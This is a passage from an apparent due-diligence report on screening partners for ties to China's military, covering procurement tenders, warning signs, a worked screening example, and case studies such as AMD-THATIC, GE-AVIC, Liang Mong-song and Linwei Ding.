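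The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters could not verify all of the tenders. Reuters itself counted about a dozen tenders for 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, according to Taiwan News. The two counts may differ because of access, search terms or dates, but both show demand.

The tenders are much better evidence about the contractors, such as 100 Trust, than about DeepSeek as a company. DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a PLA contractor may need nothing more from it. Similarly, a reseller's offer of Nvidia chips to the PLA is better evidence about the reseller than about Nvidia. The tenders also don't show how widely the military uses the models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick found further requests for DeepSeek and for Alibaba's Qwen models in 2025, but warned that public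 procurement documents do not support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

### Licences, lists and warning signs

Chinese companies need licences to make certain products for the military. A web search for a company's Chinese name together with "GJB", the abbreviation for China's military product standards, often turns up two of the four main licences. Some firms do not publicise their licences, and between 2015 and 2018 China shortened the list of products that require one by 62 per cent, to 285. A licence is therefore strong evidence that a company does military work or wants to, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

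A partner's absence from official lists likewise proves little about its military ties. If the partner is on the Entity List or the Pentagon's 1260H list, the company must deal with the legal consequences at once. Some rules also extend blacklists to subsidiaries of listed companies, so even the legal check depends on the ownership search.

Angliviel de la Beaumelle and colleagues turned this kind of evidence into 14 warning signs. Nine are primary signs, any one of which calls for significant caution. A company shows a primary sign if it appears on a military procurement site, holds a military production licence, hosts military inspectors, or names military-civil fusion as a business strategy. It also shows one if it works with a state defence contractor, works with a defence university, or belongs to the corporate group of either. The other two primary signs are having an office in an industrial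 zone linked to fusion and providing or receiving fusion funding.

Five secondary signs are reasons to research a partner further: attending defence conferences, exhibiting at military trade shows, hosting a state-approved laboratory, importing sensitive technology, and investing through third parties to gain access to others' technology.

The signs are useful for deciding where to look, but nobody has measured how well they predict military work. Angliviel de la Beaumelle and colleagues derived them from companies they already knew to have defence links, without checking how often other companies show the same signs. Some are probably common among companies without such links. One of the fusion-linked zones is Zhongguancun in Beijing, where many of China's leading technology companies have their offices, so an address there is very weak evidence that a software firm does military work. A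 company without defence links is much less likely to hold a military production licence.

### China South Rail

The timing of the signs matters too, as the history of the British company Dynex Semiconductor shows. In 2008 a subsidiary of China South Rail, a state-owned train manufacturer, bought 75 per cent of Dynex Semiconductor's Canadian parent, Dynex Power. Dynex made insulated-gate bipolar transistors, high-power electronic switches important in modern locomotives. Angliviel de la Beaumelle and colleagues accept that the deal may have been genuinely civilian.

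The buyer kept Dynex's staff and expanded its research team from 12 people to 40 by 2013, including researchers from China. From 2012, Dynex's managers helped build a similar factory in Zhuzhou and shared their manufacturing know-how with its team. Press reports in 2017 and 2018, citing unnamed military and company sources, linked the Chinese-made switches to an electromagnetic catapult for aircraft carriers and to a railgun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force.

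Someone applying the 14 signs in 2008 would have found little beyond an import of sensitive technology, which is only a secondary sign. The primary signs came later. In 2013 other China South Rail subsidiaries began to obtain military production licences, and the buyer's parent institute developed the transistors with specialists from academies that do defence research. In 2014 a subsidiary appears to have won an award for dual-use products. By then, know-how that no one could take back had been moving to Zhuzhou for at least a year.

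The deal would thus have passed a check at signing, and reasonably so. An annual check would have found cause for concern in 2013, too late for the factory but in time to reconsider further cooperation. In January 2019, more than five years after the first licences, the Chinese owner bought the remaining public shares. Angliviel de la Beaumelle and colleagues found no sign that British authorities had publicly reassessed the transfer. They allege no illegality, and the case is lawful spillover unless someone broke the terms of a licence. The evidence that the catapult used Dynex's technology still comes from anonymous sources.

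### Patents, papers and what remains unknown

Papers and patents can show what a partner's engineers work on when no contract is public. A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), relied on more than 80 of them. The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences works on robots and computer vision and has ties to foreign universities, but McFaul and colleagues note that it also holds patents on drone clustering and air-combat algorithms. The search should cover the organisation's Chinese name and the researchers who would join the project. Co-authors' employers and funding notes are often more informative than a paper's title. Searches are worth repeating because secret patents can become public. By 2018, China had declassified more than 7,000 defence patents.

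The last step is to write down what the search did not settle. For each source, the file should list the search terms, the language and the date, and note whether the search found nothing or could not be done. An entry should read "No award notices under the Chinese name on the public procurement site, 2023 to 2026", which describes a search the next person can repeat, rather than "No PLA contracts", which the search cannot support.

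The House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) report on Chinese AI models, a joint investigation with the House's China committee, covers Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, in an annex. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), people associated with a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees inferred from these visits, with "moderate confidence", that the unit has a channel to Zhipu, but they did not report what was said at the meetings. A partner's file should record the visits as observed, the channel as inferred, and the subject of the meetings as unknown.

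### A screening example

An example with invented numbers shows how little a list check can achieve by itself. A company is considering 1,000 possible partners, 50 of which supply the military. An official list includes 10 of the 50, but outdated entries and similar names also lead the company to flag 10 other firms wrongly. The company rejects these 20, half of which have no military business, and clears the other 980. The 40 suppliers it missed make up about 4 per cent of the cleared group, compared with 5 per cent of all candidates.

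Now suppose the company searches procurement awards for the 980 candidates. It finds half of the 40 remaining suppliers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 940, or about 19. That leaves 20 suppliers among 941 cleared candidates, about 2 per cent. The real result would probably be worse, because both checks would miss a firm that does only classified work.

A broader test finds more suppliers but also wrongly flags more firms. Suppose the company flags every candidate that shows any of the 14 warning signs, and that this catches 45 of the 50 suppliers and a fifth of the other 950 candidates. It would then flag 235 candidates, of which 190, or 81 per cent, do no military work. Five suppliers would remain among the 765 candidates it cleared, less than 1 per cent.

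The results also depend on how common military suppliers are among the candidates. At 2 per cent, the 2019 estimate for China's private high-tech firms, 1,000 candidates would include 20 suppliers. A list with the same accuracy would identify four of them and still wrongly flag about 10 other firms, so more than two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

### The cost of a false accusation

Rejecting all 235 candidates flagged by the broad test would mean losing 190 legitimate partners to avoid 45 military suppliers. The company may well accept that for a sensitive technology that few others can supply, such as an advanced chip design, but it makes no sense for a payroll system. The company could instead give flagged candidates a second, more careful check, which takes staff time but spares most of the 190.

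McFaul and colleagues warn that blanket restrictions on work with Chinese universities could disrupt productive research and weaken American science, and that a country acting without its allies could isolate its own researchers. A university may have thousands of researchers, and one laboratory's contract for drone software is poor evidence that a colleague in the medical school does military work. If a foreign partner labels the whole university military, that colleague loses the collaboration too, despite having done nothing wrong.

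Angliviel de la Beaumelle and colleagues caution that the signs they identify are not evidence of wrongdoing. Supplying one's own army is legal in China, as it is in the United States, and a partner with a military contract may not have broken any promise. Before refusing such a partner, the company should show it the record and ask for an explanation, unless doing so is illegal or would compromise an investigation. Some flags will turn out to concern another firm with a similar name, or a subsidiary that the partner sold years ago.

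Specific entries in the company's file also limit the damage a mistake does. An entry such as "won a PLA contract for drone navigation software, March 2024, copy attached" records what happened and includes a document the next reader can check. The label "military company" does neither, and it is much harder to remove once other firms have copied it.

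## Joint ventures and shared subsidiaries

In some industries every serious partner has a military parent, so a company may still want a deal after finding one. *The PLA's Unlikely Wingman* (Binder and Northrop, 2020) cites an estimate by Tai Ming Cheung, a University of California specialist in China's defence industry, that the aircraft maker AVIC is about 60 per cent commercial and 40 per cent military. Anyone approving a venture with such a group needs to know how capabilities could pass from the venture to the group's military side, and what could prevent it.

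### From the venture to the parent

A venture usually starts with a licence for one product, and the contract specifies what the venture may do with it. The foreign parent supplies designs, software, production instructions, machine tools and test equipment. Its engineers teach local staff to meet its tolerances and to keep the records that an aviation regulator requires.

Any leak happens inside the partner's group, after the transfers specified in the contract are complete. An engineer may return from a posting at the venture to the parent, which also makes weapons. The venture's suppliers, now able to do more precise work, may take orders from the parent's military factories. American export rules cover transfers of controlled items between companies within China, but nearly everyone in a position to notice such a transfer works for the group.

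The House Select Committee on China (2026) argued in a March letter to the US defence secretary that partnerships such as those of the French engine maker Safran had taught Chinese firms to design, manufacture and certify aircraft. In the committee's view, this let China skip early phases of development and modernise its air force faster. One of its examples is a venture that Safran set up in 2011 with Xi'an Aircraft Industry Group (XAC), an AVIC subsidiary, to make parts of the housings around jet engines. By 2016 the venture had assembled 8,000 doors for thrust reversers, which help airliners brake on landing and military aircraft land on short runways. XAC also developed China's Y-20 military transport and H-6 bomber.

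The committee did not show that any drawings or workers had moved from the venture to XAC's military lines. Its case rests on a shared owner and a plausible military use. Outsiders seldom have stronger evidence, because know-how moves without paperwork. The committee also argued that a venture strengthens AVIC's finances and reputation even if no technology leaks. By that standard, no barrier inside a venture could be sufficient, and the only remedy would be not to form one.

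Binder and Northrop found that at least seven AVIC-related deals passed CFIUS review between 2010 and 2015. Brendan Mulvaney, who directed the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, told them that each acquisition had looked harmless, and that only the combination revealed how China might be fixing a problem such as its jet engines. Kevin Wolf, a Commerce Department official who sat on CFIUS in those years, said reviewers had assumed that China would divert what it bought, so they probably approved only items of low sensitivity. Both may be right, since items that are harmless individually can still be useful in combination. A company with several ventures in one Chinese group faces the same problem and should review them together.

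Patrick Jenevein's company, Tang Energy, ran wind-power ventures with AVIC between 1996 and 2014. Jenevein said AVIC cared less about generating electricity than about what it could learn from the engines and propellers for military aircraft. He was in several lawsuits against AVIC at the time, so his account deserves less weight. James Mulvenon, a specialist on China's air force, warned against treating every AVIC purchase as part of a military plan.

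### Helicopters

Eurocopter's contract to help China develop a transport helicopter is the standard example of a civilian collaboration that appears to have contributed to a weapon. Cliff and colleagues inferred its link to the Z-10 attack helicopter from timing and size. In 2013, however, Sergey Mikheyev, the chief designer of the Russian helicopter maker Kamov, disclosed that Kamov had drawn up the Z-10's preliminary design under a secret contract with the Chinese government in 1995, two years before Eurocopter's contract. Eurocopter therefore can't have supplied the concept, but its engineers could still have helped with the detailed work of turning the preliminary design into an aircraft. Pratt & Whitney Canada, whose case centered on export licensing, supplied engines for the prototypes.

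The House committee sees a pattern in which French companies help China develop a civilian helicopter and the PLA then absorbs the technology. Its longest example supports this less than it seems to, because the civilian project was a stage in military development that was already under way. China based the Z-8 military helicopter on the French Super Frelon, then based the civilian AC313, which first flew in 2010, on the Z-8. The Chinese navy later used AC313 technology in its Z-18 transport.

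The AC352 is a better test because it began as a civilian program. Safran jointly developed its engine, the WZ-16, with the Aero Engine Corporation of China (AECC), which also supplies the PLA. In March 2026 the committee warned that the AC352 could become the platform for a military version. China Money Network's *House China Committee Urges U.S. to Block Certification of Chinese Aircraft* (2026) reports that by November the committee was asking Airbus, Eurocopter's parent, about help with the Z-15, the Chinese name for the same family of helicopter. The committee described the Z-15 as a helicopter for the Chinese military. If the PLA fields it in numbers, its origin in a joint civilian program will be much easier to establish than the Z-10's.

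### AMD and THATIC

The clearest case in semiconductors involves x86 processors, which run most servers and personal computers. In February 2016 the American chip maker AMD, which was short of money, agreed to a joint venture with Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment (THATIC), an investment arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The venture would pay AMD $293 million in licence fees, plus royalties. Smith (2016), in *China Calling*, reported that AMD would contribute x86 designs and "significant engineering" resources, so the deal involved AMD's staff as well as its designs. THATIC would contribute the financing and the remaining technical resources.

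AMD and THATIC set up two companies. AMD held 51 per cent of Haiguang Microelectronics (HMC) and 30 per cent of Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design (Hygon), according to TechPowerUp. HMC licensed AMD's first-generation Zen design to Hygon, which used it to design server processors and sold them under the name Dhyana. An outside factory made the chips.

The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Tried to Stop China Acquiring World-Class Chips. China Got Them Anyway* explained that AMD's majority in HMC let it keep control of the company that handled its intellectual property. The Chinese majority in Hygon let the partners present the processors as Chinese products, which the Chinese government badly wanted. But AMD's control did not extend beyond HMC to the finished processors or their customers.

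The supercomputer maker Sugon was the majority owner of THATIC, which was the majority owner of Hygon. Sugon also supplied the military. As late as December 2016, its website described contributing to China's national defence as the company's "fundamental mission", so the military tie was publicly visible in the year of the deal.

### What Washington objected to

Pentagon officials learned of the plan shortly before AMD announced it, from a presentation in which the partners told a Chinese audience that the deal could make China a leader in processors. The officials tried to get AMD to submit the deal to CFIUS. AMD declined, arguing that the committee had no authority over such a venture, and the Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, eventually agreed. In June 2017 the Commerce Department wrote to AMD that it suspected a breach of export controls, and AMD replied that it was complying. Some officials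 believed that AMD had designed the two-company structure to get around the rules. AMD said it had chosen the structure for business and technical reasons, and to comply with the rules.

The government did not give its reasons publicly until June 2019, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, published *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019). The bureau listed Sugon, THATIC, Hygon and HMC, one of which was AMD's majority-owned venture. It found that Sugon was involved in activities contrary to national security, citing the company's public acknowledgment that its supercomputers had military users. It found only a significant risk of such involvement by the other three, because of who owned them.

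The notice identified Sugon as one of three organisations leading China's effort to build exascale supercomputers, which perform a billion billion calculations per second and can be used for civilian research and for designing nuclear weapons. It did not mention AMD or allege that a Dhyana processor had reached a weapons program. The bureau also listed THATIC under the English name Higon, one letter away from Hygon, so people searching for either company could easily confuse the two.

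### What AMD replied

*AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* (Tom's Hardware) printed AMD's full reply to the Journal. AMD said it had briefed the Defense and Commerce departments from 2015 and that no agency had objected before it formed the ventures. According to AMD, the Commerce Department had told it that the technology was not restricted, and better-performing processors were already on sale. AMD also said it had built in protections against reverse engineering, but did not describe them. The Journal stood by its reporting, according to Fortune (2019).

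The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. AMD needed no export licence because it had removed parts of the design, such as encryption, that would have required one. The Journal objected that China did not need those parts. A company could satisfy an export rule written around particular features by deleting them, but the Pentagon was worried about how much the whole design would help Sugon, which the rule did not measure.

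Some people in the industry doubted that the AMD deal helped China much. TechNode's *Did AMD really give away keys to the kingdom* (2019) argued that reporters had believed companies that were passing off imports as a domestic breakthrough, and that the deal did not meaningfully reduce China's dependence on American chips. If so, the Chinese engineers had learned to produce a processor close to AMD's but not to design its successor. China also had a partial substitute in Zhaoxin, a Shanghai venture with Taiwan's VIA that was already designing slower x86 chips. But a supercomputer builder can use a finished design even if its engineers can't improve it. Experts told the Journal that Sugon had already used the chips in what might prove to be the world's fastest supercomputer.

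On the public record, this is a case of lawful spillover. AMD faced no public penalty over the suspicion in the 2017 letter, and no published contract term forbade sales to Sugon's military customers. Such a term would have been worth asking for in 2016, although AMD would have had trouble enforcing it with a 30 per cent stake in Hygon.

### Microsoft and CETC

In December 2015, Microsoft and CETC, the defence electronics group, announced a plan to provide a version of Windows 10 for Chinese government offices. They formed a joint venture, C&M Information Technologies, with CETC owning 51 per cent and Microsoft 49 per cent. When Microsoft presented this edition in May 2017, it said it would remove features such as OneDrive, its online file storage, and let the government manage updates and use its own encryption. One of the first trial customers was Westone, a security company within the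 CETC group.

The venture gave CETC practice in configuring and securing Windows across large organisations, which is useful in a military headquarters as well as a customs office. It probably gave CETC little else that the PLA could not already get, since Windows was on sale throughout China. No public evidence ties the edition to a weapon or command system. But the venture shows how hard it is to place a boundary inside such a group, because a rule against military customers would still have allowed sales to Westone, whose parent makes military radars.

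### *China's Wingmen*

The argument about CFIUS that AMD won in 2016 came up again on 19 November 2026, when the House Select Committee on China published *China's Wingmen*, a report on its year-long investigation of Western aerospace companies. *Investigation Details How Western Government Policy Enabled China's Rise in the Skies* (2026), the summary issued with it, found that Western companies passed advanced technology and know-how to Chinese aerospace firms under lawful commercial arrangements. The committee described the companies' part in military-civil fusion as inadvertent.

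The committee's second and most specific finding is that Honeywell, GE Aerospace and Collins repeatedly obtained licences to transfer controlled technology for Chinese commercial aircraft projects involving military end users or other military-linked entities. These licences were not necessarily permission to arm the PLA, because "military end user" describes an organisation rather than what it does with a particular part. Shanghai Aircraft Manufacturing, for example, makes the C919 airliner, but it has also built or repaired more than 3,400 aircraft for the Chinese air force and navy. The Commerce Department has classed it as a military end user since December 2020. A licence to send it a part for the C919 would count towards the committee's finding even if the part were used only in the airliner.

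The licences show that American officials knew who the customers were and approved the transfers anyway. The committee added that the system relied on companies to check partners they had commercial reasons to keep, and that past enforcement cases had exposed weak compliance.

CFIUS does not review an American company's contribution of know-how to a new firm in China, because no foreigner is buying into an American business. Congress considered closing this gap in 2018. An early draft of the law that widened CFIUS's powers would have covered some technology transfers to foreign ventures, but companies objected, and Congress left such transfers to export controls. The House committee now wants the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese aerospace through its outbound investment program, and Congress to write the restriction into law.

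The committee's last finding is that restrictions by the United States alone would hurt American companies without denying China much, because allied firms would take the business. RAND said much the same in 2011. The committee therefore wants to use American contracts to pressure the allies. It proposed barring taxpayer money for companies that build up an adversary's military and setting a presumption against French takeovers of American aerospace firms until the buyers cut their ties to military-civil fusion.

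France is the committee's main target partly because the committee could not find out what French companies were doing. In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) reported that Airbus had seemed willing to answer its questions but that the French government controlled what the company could disclose. Airbus had opened its second A320 assembly line in Tianjin that October, in a region that the Chinese government had designated for military-civil fusion. The location is weak evidence of a leak, for the same reason that an address in Zhongguancun is. The French restrictions on disclosure are a more serious problem for judging Airbus's safeguards, because an outside government has no way to inspect them.

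### What the companies and China replied

*House Panel Calls for Ban on FAA Certification of Chinese Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the American companies told Reuters they had complied with export law. According to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *美国国会建议严控对华航空航天投资 空客GE面临新风险* (2026), they also said the US government had approved all their cooperation. Since the committee itself called the transfers lawful, the companies concede its main finding and dispute only whether anybody did wrong.

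China's embassy in Washington objected to "politicising" trade and stretching the idea of national security, without addressing any particular transfer. Chu (2026) quoted a more substantive objection in the state-run Global Times article *US congressional report calling for Chinese-made planes to be denied certification*. Wang Ya'nan, who edits a Beijing aerospace magazine, said that Boeing's and Airbus's investments in Chinese supply chains involve only non-critical civilian technology. That may be true, but the licences in the committee's second finding were for controlled technology from other companies. Wang also warned that China could retaliate with similar measures, which a company with a factory in Tianjin has to take seriously.

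### The wall inside GE's avionics venture

GE made the most detailed public attempt to keep a Chinese venture away from military work. It announced the venture with AVIC in November 2009. Four months earlier, a court had convicted Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer, of economic espionage after agents found 300,000 pages of Boeing documents that he had collected for AVIC. The partners were to supply electronics for the C919, including its integrated modular avionics, which are shared computers that run many of an aircraft's functions in place of a separate box for each.

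GE Aviation's *Avionics Joint Venture (JV) with Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC)* (2011) describes terms that limited the venture to commercial aviation work and barred it from supporting any military application. Independent auditors would check compliance. GE also negotiated non-compete agreements and legal remedies for breaches. GE said it had spent three years working out these protections and had briefed Congress and the Defense and Commerce departments.

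The remaining safeguard was to keep some technology out of the venture. GE would not transfer its existing synthetic vision technology, which shows pilots the terrain ahead when they cannot see it. GE would supply the flight recorders and the flight management system, and the venture would buy most of the displays from its parents and other companies. Buying finished displays would teach the venture how to install them but very little about how to make them.

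An audit can find a military order, an unexplained shipment or a shared server. It is much less likely to detect that an engineer who spent five years on the C919's computers has joined a fighter program, because the venture's rules need not stop AVIC from moving its own staff. The ban on military work applies to the venture, so AVIC can still employ these engineers elsewhere and use what they know. GE could have asked AVIC to keep venture engineers off military projects for a period after each posting and to list where they went, but it did not mention such a condition.

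GE also worded its assurances carefully. It said the modular avionics had "no immediate application for military aircraft", which did not rule out a later one. Its promise about synthetic vision covered only existing technology, although GE expected the venture to create new technology. By March 2026 the House committee was naming modular avionics, flight management systems and cockpit displays among commercial technologies that armed forces can easily adapt. All three were in the venture's original package for the C919.

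### Proxy boards and security agreements

The US government has a much stricter model for its own defence secrets. When a foreign company buys an American contractor that handles classified work, the Pentagon can require a proxy agreement. The owner gives its voting rights to government-approved American citizens with security clearances. They run the business, while the owner keeps the profits and a say in a few major decisions, such as a sale or merger.

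A special security agreement is less strict. The foreign owner may put its own representative on the board, but approved outside directors must outnumber the owner's. The American subsidiary of Britain's BAE Systems has one of these agreements. In either arrangement, the contractor needs approved plans for visits, electronic communication and services shared with the parent. It reports every year on its compliance to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which can put its clearance, and therefore its classified business, at risk.

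The US government decides who can be trusted to run a foreign-owned contractor, inspects the premises and can end the contractor's work. GE's page named no government inspector for its venture, and GE itself would have had to pursue AVIC for breach of contract, at the risk of losing its place on the C919. The tasks also differ, because a proxy board keeps information in the United States away from an owner who has no right to see it, while a joint venture deliberately teaches its partner's engineers and then tries to limit how they use what they learned.

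Part of the American model would still apply to a joint venture. Outside directors could have the right to see staff moves and customer lists, and to report a breach directly to the foreign partner's government. A Chinese state group might refuse these terms, which would be useful to know before signing. Chinese law could also limit what the directors may send abroad.

### Microsoft's assurances on G42

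Microsoft's 2024 deal with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, falls between a private contract and a government agreement. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion for a minority stake, its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. American officials worried mainly about G42's ties to China, including its use of Huawei equipment. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so from the start it was hard to separate the commercial customer from the Emirati state.

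Microsoft and G42 signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a binding set of security and responsible-use commitments they developed in consultation with both governments. G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London rather than in UAE courts.

That is a better remedy than GE is known to have had, but Microsoft still has to decide to use it against a company in which it has invested. The American government has more direct power over the hardware. When the Commerce Department approved exports of advanced chips to a Microsoft data centre in the UAE in late 2024, it restricted who could have access. The assurance agreement also focuses on keeping technology from third parties, above all China. Microsoft's announcement did not include the exact terms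 on government customers, which are needed to assess possible use by the UAE's own armed forces.

### Evidence that the walls held

There is no public audit result for GE's venture. GE promises audits on its page but does not name the auditor or say who would see the findings. *China's Wingmen* does not accuse the venture of breaking its terms in any of its five main findings, and the experts whom RAND consulted in 2017 had no evidence of a military transfer. But this clean record covers only one venture, and the chance of detecting a violation is unknown, so it puts no useful upper limit on the risk. The committee's finding about GE's licences doesn't show whether the firewall worked, because the firewall covered the venture's own work and GE could lawfully supply other Chinese companies with the government's permission.

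In the AMD case, the Entity List came late. Tom's Hardware reported licensing revenue from the Chinese venture of $88 million in 2016, $52 million in 2017, $86 million in 2018 and $60 million in the first three months of 2019, a total of $286 million against a full fee of $293 million. Some of the revenue may have been royalties, but if payments roughly followed deliveries, most of the technology had arrived before the listing. AMD said it had stopped technology transfers to the listed companies. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2019 that AMD was licensing no further designs to the venture, which confined it to the first-generation Zen, and as far as is known, that limit held. THATIC, now called Hygon Information Technology, sold shares in Shanghai in 2022 and was still selling x86 processors in 2025. Outsiders can't tell how much of the newer chips comes from AMD's design and how much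 from Hygon's own engineers.

There is little measured evidence that even the strict American rules for foreign-owned contractors work. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's security service could not ensure that its oversight was sufficient. The service relied on contractors to report their foreign dealings and did not centrally collect data that would show whether the protections worked. The finding is old, the Pentagon has since reorganised the service, and the audit did not show that proxy boards fail. Microsoft's agreement with G42 is too recent to judge, and too little of it is public.

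The firewall with the best evidence is withholding a technology altogether, and that evidence comes from aircraft engines. GE and Safran's joint company sells finished engines for the C919, an airliner made by China's state manufacturer COMAC, but keeps the most demanding parts of the design to itself. In February 2025, aerospace analyst Aboulafia (2025) testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that joint ventures, and probably theft, had helped China make progress in engines and aircraft systems. But he thought China was still a long way from independence, particularly in engines. A few months later, the Commerce Department suspended export licences for engines and for key parts from Honeywell and Collins. The Air Current reported that both of COMAC's airliners, the C909 and C919, still relied exclusively on Western engines.

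The suspension was a bargaining move. According to Mexico Business News' *US Lets GE Resume Jet Engine Exports to China's COMAC*, Washington imposed it in response to Chinese curbs on rare earths and lifted it within weeks. It still showed that China could not replace GE's engines after years of cooperation. Withholding technology is only part of the reason, because jet engines are hard to copy even with help. But China was able to put its own engine into the J-20 fighter, where it could accept higher fuel use and more frequent overhauls than an airline would. The firewall therefore did more to protect GE's airliner business than to hold back the Chinese air force.

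## Staff moves and joint research

GE and Safran could keep their most demanding engine parts out of China because they controlled where those parts went. Knowledge is harder to contain because engineers take it with them when they change jobs, go home after a degree or finish a year working beside a partner's staff.

Some of what staff who change employers have learned is tacit knowledge. Making an advanced memory chip takes hundreds of steps, and the written recipe gives the settings for each one. It usually leaves out the settings the team tried and abandoned, and the early signs that a batch is going wrong. People who have run the line for years know both, and can help a new team avoid mistakes that would delay it by months.

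VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* describes how a Samsung employee copied a recipe line by line into a company notebook so that the security department would not notice. The notebook went to a former Samsung director who had become head of development at CXMT, a Chinese maker of memory chips. South Korean prosecutors found a 98.2 per cent match between the two companies' materials. CXMT was mass-producing a recent generation of memory seven years after its founding, probably helped by both the notebook and the director's knowledge of how Samsung worked.

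### Four routes

Know-how travels with people in four main ways.

- Hiring away: a company recruits someone who already has the skill. This is lawful unless a contract or a court order forbids it.
- Return after training: a student or young researcher learns abroad and takes a job at home, sometimes years later.
- Secondment: a partner sends its own staff to work in a joint project and later moves them to other work, as AVIC could do with engineers from its avionics venture with GE.
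- Insider theft: an employee takes files or samples without permission.

Theft is the easiest of these routes to prosecute because it leaves evidence. With the others, the only evidence is usually a change of employer, which is legal in most cases, so companies have to address them in contracts before anyone moves.

### Liang Mong-song

The best-documented hiring case in semiconductors began in February 2009, when Liang Mong-song left Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker. He had been a senior research director and worked on successive generations of its manufacturing process. The industry labels these generations in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for denser chips.

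Liang had agreed not to work for a competitor for two years. He taught at a university in Taiwan, then from October 2010 at South Korea's Sungkyunkwan University, whose main backer is Samsung. He did some of his teaching at Samsung's training institute. In July 2011, five months after the agreement expired, he joined Samsung as a chief technology officer. More than 20 other TSMC employees reportedly went to Samsung with him.

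TSMC sued, and TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015) describes the rulings. Taiwan's Intellectual Property Court at first ordered Liang not to disclose TSMC's trade secrets or information about its research staff, but let him keep his job because his two-year non-compete had expired. On appeal, the court took account of Samsung's ties to the university where he had taught, and barred him from working for Samsung in any form until the end of 2015. The Supreme Court upheld that order in August 2015. This was the first time a Taiwanese court had barred a former executive from working for a competitor after a non-compete had expired.

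These were civil orders about what Liang could do next. They did not prove that he leaked secrets, though press accounts often describe them that way. According to CDRinfo, the ruling relied on outside experts' analysis of key manufacturing processes. An expert report that TSMC commissioned found that Samsung's chips had once resembled those of IBM, which had licensed technology to Samsung, but came to resemble TSMC's after 2009. This suggests that Liang may have shared TSMC's secrets, but Samsung could also have learned from the other engineers it hired or by taking TSMC's chips apart.

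TSMC also argued that even if Liang disclosed nothing, his advice on which direction to take would save Samsung time and money. Samsung was struggling to move from 28 nm to 20 nm, and he urged it to skip 20 nm and go straight to 14 nm. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC's Traitor, From Samsung's Mercenary to China's Semiconductor Hero* reports that in 2015 Samsung became the first company to manufacture at 14 nm. TSMC's chairman had conceded in January that his company would lose that year's race. The Supreme Court ruled seven months later, and its ruling had only four months left to run.

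In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, which is partly state-owned. SMIC was selling 14 nm chips within about three years, and in a letter that leaked in late 2020 he wrote that his team had finished developing a 7 nm process. Huawei put a 7 nm SMIC chip in a phone in 2023. *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026) describes a newer Huawei processor made on SMIC's third generation of 7 nm-class technology, with some wires packed more tightly than in Intel's latest process. SMIC is still well behind TSMC, which was preparing to mass-produce 2 nm chips in 2025. Liang remains in SMIC's core management and received more than 80,000 restricted share units in April 2026, according to SETN's *梁孟松低調神隱4年*.

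Nobody can say how much of this progress is due to Liang, because SMIC also had state money, imported machines and many other experienced engineers, while American export controls held it back. His success at two companies in a row makes it more likely that he contributed. The main public source on SMIC's military ties is the US government, which put the company on the Entity List in December 2020 over its alleged dealings with China's military industry. SMIC denies working for the military. Liang broke no known order by joining SMIC, so any military benefit from his move would be lawful spillover.

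### Dongfan Chung and Linwei Ding

Chung's contact with AVIC began in 1985, when one of its subsidiaries wrote to invite him to China to talk about subjects including metal fatigue in aircraft and helicopter rotors. Binder and Northrop report that federal agents who searched his home in 2006 found letters in which several AVIC divisions told him what to collect. Some of the Boeing papers he had kept were about the Space Shuttle and the Delta IV rocket. A court sentenced him to 15 years, and he died in prison in 2020.

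AVIC makes the PLA's fighters, and the letters show that it asked for the material, so the recipient was military. The public account of the case doesn't establish whether any Boeing document improved a Chinese weapon.

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for its supercomputing data centres. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The material covered the hardware and software Google uses to train large AI models. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own company, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent program sponsored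 by the Shanghai government.

In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government or knowledge that the theft would do so. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said the theft was for China's benefit. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence but let the theft counts stand, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The trial evidence did not show that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to hand secrets to anyone in it, according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge also called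 the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

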